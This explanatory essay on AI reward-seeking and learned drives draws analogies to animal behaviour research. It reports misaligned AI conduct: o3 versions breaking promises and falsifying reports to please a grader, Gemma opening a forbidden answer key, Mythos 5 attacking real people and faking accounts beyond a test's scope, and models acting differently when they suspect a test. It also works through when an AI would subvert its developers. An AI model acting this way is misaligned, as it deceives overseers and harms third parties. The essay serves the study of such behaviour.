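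To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please, and the grader-trained version sided with the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-trained version leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The original model already leaned that way, and the user-trained version had learned its new preference least thoroughly of the three. The grader gap is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whether one version seeks reward.

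### What changed as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from different points in a training run that focused on the model's abilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of programming style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They needed 36 separately trained copies of each version to cover the three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference.

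The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew between the first and last versions, whether the other party was users, the leadership or the law. The gap changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to any authority they read about. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

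They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. They recorded how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a percentage close to 0 or 100 has little room to move. On that scale, the gap in the table grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. They found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to regulators.

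The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any of the documents. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise almost every time. Such a model can appear honest in a test and become dishonest once it thinks that nobody is rewarding honesty.

The models sometimes gave their reasons. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the versions reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least some of those actions came without any such reasoning, so a developer who only read the model's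 reasoning would have missed them.

The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and another researcher couldn't reproduce the trend in the open model Olmo 3. The extra training may also have changed the copies in ways nobody measured. But all the versions received the same documents, so differences between the documents can't easily explain why later versions responded more strongly than earlier ones.

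### Narrow tricks that look like reward-seeking

A model can cheat without thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test so that the computer skips it. This raises the model's score, so it looks like reward-seeking, but it may be a routine that difficult tests trigger. Conversely, a model that cares only about reward may never cheat if it believes the grader would catch it.

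The grader gap can distinguish a goal from a habit because it measures behavior unrelated to the cheating a model learned in training. A model that has learned only to skip tests should not change its quotation marks when it learns which ones a grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both models had learned to cheat by changing the files that tested their work.

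| Model | Average grader gap before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures cover only one choice of programming style, on short tasks. The documents didn't mention changing test files, so gpt-oss-120b had probably learned a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as a way to cheat. This is less clear for Kimi. Redwood had also noticed that Kimi learned reward-seeking more slowly, which fits its smaller gap. But the documents were about OpenAI, and a model from another company may respond less to what OpenAI's grader rewards.

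Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that as Claude Fable 5 trained, its internal activity increasingly distinguished tasks it could exploit for reward from tasks it couldn't. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping to produce the behaviour, as with the Sokoban plans.

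### How this differs from spoiling the food

Like the rats in Adams and Dickinson's outcome devaluation experiments, the copies of o3 had to combine two things they had learned separately. They learned the grader's preferences from text, and the researchers did not reward them for acting on those preferences.

But the two experiments changed different parts of a planner's calculation. Illness lowered the value of a pellet to the rat, while the documents changed the probability that an action would earn the grader's approval, without changing the value of that approval. In this respect, using documents is closer to contingency degradation, which tests what an animal knows about the effects of its action.

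Suppose one copy of a model believes double quotation marks have a 90 per cent chance of earning approval, and another believes they have a 10 per cent chance. If approval is worth 1, double quotation marks are worth 0.9 to the first copy and 0.1 to the second. If approval is worth nothing, they are worth nothing to either copy, and this calculation gives the copies no reason to behave differently. If the copies do behave differently, that grader gap is therefore some evidence that approval matters to the model, as well as that the model can predict what earns it.

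The model might keep trying to please the grader even if approval became worthless. One employee may write reports in the style a manager likes in order to get promoted, while another does so because pleasing the manager has become a habit. Both will adapt if the manager's taste changes, but only the first will stop trying to please the manager once the manager can no longer promote anyone. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses it to get something else.

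In a closer equivalent of devaluation, researchers would teach every copy of the model the same facts about what the grader likes, then teach half the copies that developers now discard this grader's scores. If the model wanted approval as a means to something else, those copies should lose interest in pleasing the grader. If they continued as before, they might value approval for its own sake or comply out of habit, and the result wouldn't show which.

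### Replaying an attack

A much more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

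AISI then replayed the situation in simulations, where the model couldn't reach anyone real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in situations where the model frequently attacked, it often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

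Like Adams's heavily trained rats, which kept pressing for pellets they disliked, Mythos 5 seemed to have relevant knowledge that did not affect what it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues found comparable problems in models from several companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

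### Habit and other explanations

Mythos 5 might have learned a habit of attacking whenever it saw an opening. Training on security tasks could well produce such a habit if breaking into systems was usually rewarded and the targets were never real people. A habit would also explain why information about the target made no difference. But unlike pressing a lever, submitting code and then inventing people to argue for it takes several steps, each suited to the one before. Also, in 34 of the original 43 runs, the model didn't go beyond the scope of the test, so the opportunity alone didn't reliably trigger an attack.

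The model may instead have pursued the flag and given little weight to the harm. In other incidents involving its models, Anthropic found what it calls "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of producing a flag worth 1, and the model counts harm to a real person as a loss of only 0.1. If it puts the chance that the target is real at 50 per cent, the attack has an expected value of 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25, and if it is certain the target is real, the value is still 0.2. Such a model would describe the attack as harmful and still continue, which is roughly what AISI observed.

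The model may also not have believed what it was told. Järviniemi and colleagues report that it frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. This conclusion was correct in the replays, where nobody was real. AISI's result is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to real people than if the model had clearly believed what it was told. But the model also mistakenly reasoned that its target was simulated in the original incident, where the target was real.

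Anthropic also describes "biased reasoning" in the other incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. This could be a habit. If the targets in training were nearly always simulated, a model could learn to assume that a target is simulated without checking. Alternatively, the assumption could serve the model's goal by removing an objection to the attack. If it is a habit, it should also appear when it doesn't help the model finish its task, rather than mainly when it does.

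The model's words and actions may also have differed because a direct question about harm prompted it to think about an issue it otherwise ignores, or because the question looked like a test of its ethics. In the second case, its answer would reflect what it expects a grader to want. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may care more about the people they could harm, or they may just be better at recognizing tests.

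The explanation that accounts for the most with the fewest assumptions is that the model pursued the flag with too little concern for harm. This explains why the attack was flexible, which a simple habit doesn't, and why attacks continued when the model could say whom they would hurt. The belief that everything was simulated probably made attacks easier, whether or not that belief was a habit. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because a model that gives itself invalid excuses in a simulation can do the same outside one.

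### An experiment that would separate them

AISI changed what the model knew about the victim, whereas the standard animal test, applied here, would change the value of the flag. A simulated replay could contain two flags, each reachable by a slow, permitted route or by a quicker attack on an outsider. After the model had learned how each attack worked, researchers would tell it that one flag no longer counted, without telling it to stop. They would then record which attacks it attempted before any feedback.

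A model attacking out of habit would go after both flags, while one pursuing the flags as a goal would attack only for the one that still counted. The researchers could also use the second flag to check whether the news had just made the model less active, as Adams and Dickinson did with the second food in their experiment. They should first ask the model which flag still counts, so that they don't mistake a misunderstanding for a habit.

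Researchers could test the other explanations by using documents like those of Højmark and colleagues to change what copies of the model believe about the victim or the grader. The main explanations predict different results from these changes.

| Cause of the attacks | The flag becomes worthless | The model believes the victim is real | The model believes the grader penalizes attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
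| Habit of attacking | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Desire for the flag, with little concern for harm | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Belief that the victim is simulated | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Desire for the grader's approval | Stop | Continue | Stop |

A real model will probably act partly on goals and partly on habits, so researchers should expect devaluation to reduce the rate of attacks but not to zero. Detecting a partial reduction takes more runs than the original test had. If the model attacked in 20 per cent of runs and devaluation halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 runs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

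Researchers could also run the same test on versions of a model from early and late in training. If long practice turns attacks into habits, as it did with lever-pressing in some of Adams's rats, the late version should respond less than the early one when the flag loses its value. If training mainly makes the model better at pursuing what it wants, the late version should respond more.

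## Whether learned drives build up and are satisfied

Illness can put a rat off a food for good, but eating its fill reduces its appetite for the food only for a while. Some of Tricomi's volunteers pressed less for a snack once they had eaten enough of it, and presumably wanted it again the next day. Lorenz thought all instinctive behaviour rises and falls like this, because each drive builds up until the animal acts on it. If AIs' learned drives also built up this way, an AI that had long gone without what it wanted might be dangerous, and developers might prevent this by giving it enough.

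### Lorenz's reservoir

Lorenz compared a drive to a tank that slowly fills with water behind a closed valve. The right sign stimulus opens the valve, and the water that runs out supplies the energy for the behaviour. Suppose the water level L rises by 1 every hour, the stimulus has a strength S, and the animal acts when

L + S ≥ 10

Two hours after the tank was last empty, the animal responds only to a stimulus of strength 8 or more. After eight hours a strength of 2 is enough, so a poor imitation will work. After ten hours the water forces the valve open and the animal acts with no stimulus at all, which ethologists call a vacuum activity. Acting empties the tank, so immediately afterwards even a stimulus of strength 9 has no effect.

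Lorenz's best-known example of vacuum activity is a hand-reared starling he described in 1937. The bird moved its head and eyes as if it were following a flying insect, took off, snapped at the air and went back to its perch. There it made the movements starlings use to kill prey, swallowed several times, and then relaxed and shook its feathers as it did after a real meal. Lorenz saw no insect, so the behavior apparently started without an external stimulus, unlike the goose's pull, which needs an egg to start it.

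A speck of dust might have triggered the starling's behavior, in which case it would be an example of a lowered threshold, which the model also predicts. Hens on wire floors pose a similar problem. They go through all the movements of dust bathing, but often beside the feed trough, where they can rake at the food as if it were dust.

Veal calves fit the model less well. Some of those fed only milk spend hours a day curling their tongues in the air, as if pulling up grass. If the movement used up a store of energy, the calves should run out much sooner.

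### Why ethologists gave up the reservoir

Daniel Lehrman's 1953 critique did much to turn ethologists against this model, although his main target was the idea that behaviour is innate. As Browne explains in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Lehrman argued that the environment can disrupt the development of every trait that biologists have studied closely, so no behaviour is present in finished form from the start. Lorenz conceded in 1965 that behaviour itself is never strictly innate, but still held that natural selection supplies some of the information that shapes it. This dispute is about where drives come from, so a learned drive could still build up and subside when satisfied, as the model describes.

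In 1960, Robert Hinde summed up his objections to the idea that drives fill and empty, which Beer (1964) reviews in *Ethology*. One is that nerve cells can't hold back impulses as a tank holds water. Another is that if a single level controlled a behaviour, an animal that responded sooner should also respond more often, more strongly and for longer. Hinde found that such measures often don't match. Beer found the same in gulls, where different measures of the tendency to incubate could be inconsistent.

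Hinde also studied mobbing in chaffinches, which gather round a predator and call. The birds responded less when he repeated a stimulus, but he needed several processes to explain the results. Some wore off in seconds, others in minutes or weeks, and some made the response stronger. Some also applied only to the repeated stimulus, whereas if the birds were emptying a tank of drive, their response to every predator should weaken.

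### Correcting a departure from a set point

By the 1950s, researchers had noticed that many sequences of behaviour end when the animal receives a particular kind of stimulation, whether or not it has used up any energy. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system compares the stimulation it receives with the expected stimulation and keeps correcting until the two match.

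Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested this on flies. A fly turns to follow stripes that move past it, but not when its own movement makes the stripes sweep across its eyes. The older explanation was that moving switches off the turning reflex. They twisted a fly's head upside down and glued it in place, which swapped the left and right eyes. If the older explanation were right, this should have made no difference when the fly moved. Instead, the fly spun in small circles until it was exhausted, because each correction increased the mismatch it was meant to remove.

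A thermostat works on the same principle, and so does much of the body. In the simplest case,

urge = k · (x* − x)

Here x is the present state, x* is the set point, and k is how strongly the animal reacts to a difference. If an animal's set point is 38 degrees and its body is at 36, its urge to seek warmth is 2k. The urge disappears at 38 degrees, even if a heater warmed the animal. In Lorenz's model, the heater would leave the tank full because the animal hasn't acted. Williams cites research in which warm surroundings felt pleasant to people who were cold and unpleasant to people who were already warm, as we would expect if they had a set point.

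This account could also explain the calves. Their tongue movements never bring grass into their mouths, so nothing tells them to stop.

Drives can still build up on this account, as a shortage grows. The shortage can be of company as well as of food or warmth. An essay in Asterisk describes work on mice by Catherine Dulac's laboratory, in which isolation produces an unpleasant state that makes the animals seek company. The laboratory identified some of the circuits involved in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

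### Attractive places that satisfy slowly

An animal can stay longer at a source that meets a need slowly than at one that meets it well. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) simulated agents with five needs, from shelter to self-fulfilment, based on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. Every need grew at each step. Each agent went to the most attractive source it remembered for its most basic unmet need, and stayed until the need was met or a more basic one became pressing.

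Lehman then added sources of belonging that were very attractive but met the need slowly. If an agent is 60 units short of belonging and loses 1 unit per step, a source that supplies 4 units per step will make up the shortfall in 60 / (4 − 1) = 20 steps. A source that supplies 1.5 units per step will take 60 / (1.5 − 1) = 120 steps, and all the agent's other needs grow in the meantime. In the simulation, agents with the slow sources spent more time trying to meet their needs but met fewer of them.

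Lehman also let an optimizer redesign the environment to keep agents occupied for as long as possible. At first the agents also met more of their needs, but the optimizer eventually filled the grid with attractive sources that barely satisfied those needs. A supernormal stimulus may therefore do the most harm when it doesn't satisfy the need that draws an animal to it.

The agents represent people using products such as social media, and Lehman wrote their rules by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that training gives an AI needs. The agents in ForageWorld did learn to manage supplies that ran down, but their designers had given them simulated bodies.

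### What can build up in a language model

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights and no body. It computes each token from its weights and the text in its context, so nothing in it changes between messages. If a user returns to a conversation after a week, the model receives the same input it would have received after a second, unless the text includes the date. Anything that builds up must do so in the context or in notes that the model saves and reads later. For example, a record of forty failed attempts can change what an agent does next.

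A model might still represent how well it is doing. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, looked for such a representation by training language models in a maze of emoji with no obvious pleasant or unpleasant meaning. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and stepping on a receipt brought a very small one. They then compared the network's activity on routes that ended at each symbol and derived one direction for reward and another for punishment.

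The two directions were nearly opposite. Subtracting the rewarded and punished averages from each other would have made the directions exactly opposite regardless of what the network had learned, so the researchers also compared routes that ended on receipts.

When Han and colleagues added the punishment direction while a model worked on unrelated tasks, the model became less confident, kept going back over its reasoning and refused more requests. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. The reward direction was also more active after right answers than wrong ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. The results held when they swapped the emoji, and adding the directions also worked in models that had never seen the maze. They conclude that training used an existing representation of how well things are going for the model's goals. They call this representation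 functional welfare and do not claim that the model feels anything.

This is evidence of a gauge, but a set point also needs something that acts to bring the reading back to normal. Williams points out that Han and colleagues don't show the model using the gauge to revise its behaviour, and that the reward in training came from outside and changed the weights directly. It is also unclear whether the reading accumulates. When a reader asked whether it tracked the total reward over a whole route, Han expected it would but hadn't tested this.

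### Seven rejections

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* provides better evidence of something building up. Its experiments compared conversations in which a user kept rejecting answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B with similar conversations designed not to frustrate the model. Another model scored Gemma's frustration from 0 to 10.

| Conversation | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in the comparison |
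|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| A user who keeps changing the demands | 7 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| A user in distress | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Frustration rose from turn to turn, then fell almost to zero after a neutral message. Gemma's own reports of negative feelings stayed high longer.

The researchers also gave Gemma chances to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved 49 per cent of the time after seven neutral replies and 65 per cent after seven rejections. Nearly all the increase came from Gemma opening the answer key more often. In one case it wrote in explanation that it had "exhausted all logical approaches".

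Something seems to build up with each rejection, as in Lorenz's tank, but Gemma didn't have to break a rule to get rid of its frustration. The rejections also gave it information. A model that knows its last seven answers were wrong has more reason to look up the right one, whether or not it is frustrated.

The researchers found that Gemma was more likely to misbehave when its internal signals of frustration or desperation were stronger just before the opportunity, even after accounting for the number of rejections. A one-standard-deviation increase in either signal would raise a 49 per cent chance of misbehaviour to about 56 per cent. But those signals might partly reflect Gemma's belief that its approach had failed. Directly increasing the desperation signal didn't produce more misbehaviour, although the researchers made only small changes to it. Rejection also didn't make Gemma worse at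 correcting arithmetic errors.

A clearer test would be to reject a model's work on one task and then give it a chance to cheat on a new, unrelated task. A general state of frustration should make the model more likely to cheat on the new task, while knowing that its earlier answers were wrong should have much less effect.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* recommends that developers test models after a run of successes or failures, and either explanation supports this. A test that always begins with a new conversation would miss the effect.

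### A reward system that keeps teaching

Animals also differ from deployed models in what happens after they act on a drive. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. According to Asterisk, the learning subsystem includes the cortex and learns from experience, while the steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and follows rules that evolution has largely fixed. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem throughout life.

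These rewards depend on the animal's situation. When a young songbird practises alone, some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from its tutor's song. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the bird performs the song without revising it. The details of Byrnes's theory are largely untested, but the songbird shows that a brain can change its own reward signals depending on what the animal is doing.

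A language model's reward, by contrast, normally stops when training does. When a rat stops getting pellets, it gradually stops pressing the lever, because its brain is still learning. But a deployed model that has learned to please graders will keep that tendency, however many conversations pass without a grader, unless someone trains it again. Satisfying the tendency won't weaken it in later conversations either.

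This could change if AI developers arrive at a design like the brain's, with continual learning and a fixed steering subsystem, as Byrnes expects. Such an AI could have drives that rise and fall over days, as an animal's do.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy some of the preferences AIs weren't meant to have. It compares these preferences to hunger. Most people would steal if they couldn't eat any other way, so a stable society makes sure they can eat without stealing. Similarly, an AI that wants high scores has less reason to deceive its developers if it can get them honestly. The developers could even use the promised reward to update a copy of the model that nobody will ever deploy.

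To find out how much to pay, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of getting caught. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no clear preference. If the AI values the thing it wants most at 1 and getting caught at 0, it values that payment at 0.99.

Suppose the AI later has a chance q of getting what it wants by subverting its developers, and believes with probability c that they will pay if it cooperates. Subversion is worthwhile only if

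q > 0.99 · c

An AI that fully trusts its developers to pay would rebel only if it were more than 99 per cent sure of success. If it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that they will pay, that threshold falls to just over 59 per cent. Without the offer, an AI that expected to get only 0.3 by cooperating would rebel if it were more than 30 per cent sure of success.

The calculation requires a preference with a ceiling, so that an AI that already has 0.99 of the maximum can gain very little more. It doesn't require anything like hunger. If an AI wanted unlimited reward, no amount that was easy to provide would come close to satisfying it.

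Redwood Research also hopes that an AI would do better work where nobody can check it if it got the same reward whatever it wrote. A hungry dog may obey a trainer who controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when there is food on the floor. With a fixed reward, the AI would have no reward-based reason to prefer one answer over another, so it could choose based on its wish to help. This should work for an AI that plans how to get reward, but it won't stop one that cheats from habit, because the cue that triggers the cheating is still there.

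The proposal could also make matters worse if an AI wants power, because satisfying its other wishes would leave it free to concentrate on getting power.

### Satiation without a need

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach an agent to stop when it has had enough, because the thousandth point of reward counts as much as the first. In ForageWorld, though, an agent with enough food earned nothing extra by eating more, and did better to drink if it was short of water. Designers could cap other rewards in the same way, but training for tasks doesn't require such caps or a survival drive.

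A language model might still act as if it were satisfied because it has learned from text about people who stop trying once they have enough. Redwood Research worries that a paid AI would become lazy and, for example, give up on a program after its tenth failed test. Further training could make it work harder, but might also cause "hedonic adaptation", so that small payments no longer satisfied it.

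The Center for AI Safety's experiment with euphorics offers a simple way to look for satiation. If models become sated, they should choose the images less often towards the end of the 100 rounds. A steady rate would suggest that the preference doesn't satiate, at least over that period.

Developers would also need to know what an AI wants. When Redwood Research tried a version of its procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two conversations, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. In the other, a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was a reward-seeker that secretly wanted "a number to go up", which suggests it considered such a preference unwelcome. Two conversations can't show whether the denials were accurate.

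Even a payment that worked would probably have to be repeated. A dog is still full an hour after eating because the food is still in its stomach. But a model begins its next conversation with no trace of the last payment, so developers would have to make the offer again and give the model some reason to believe it.
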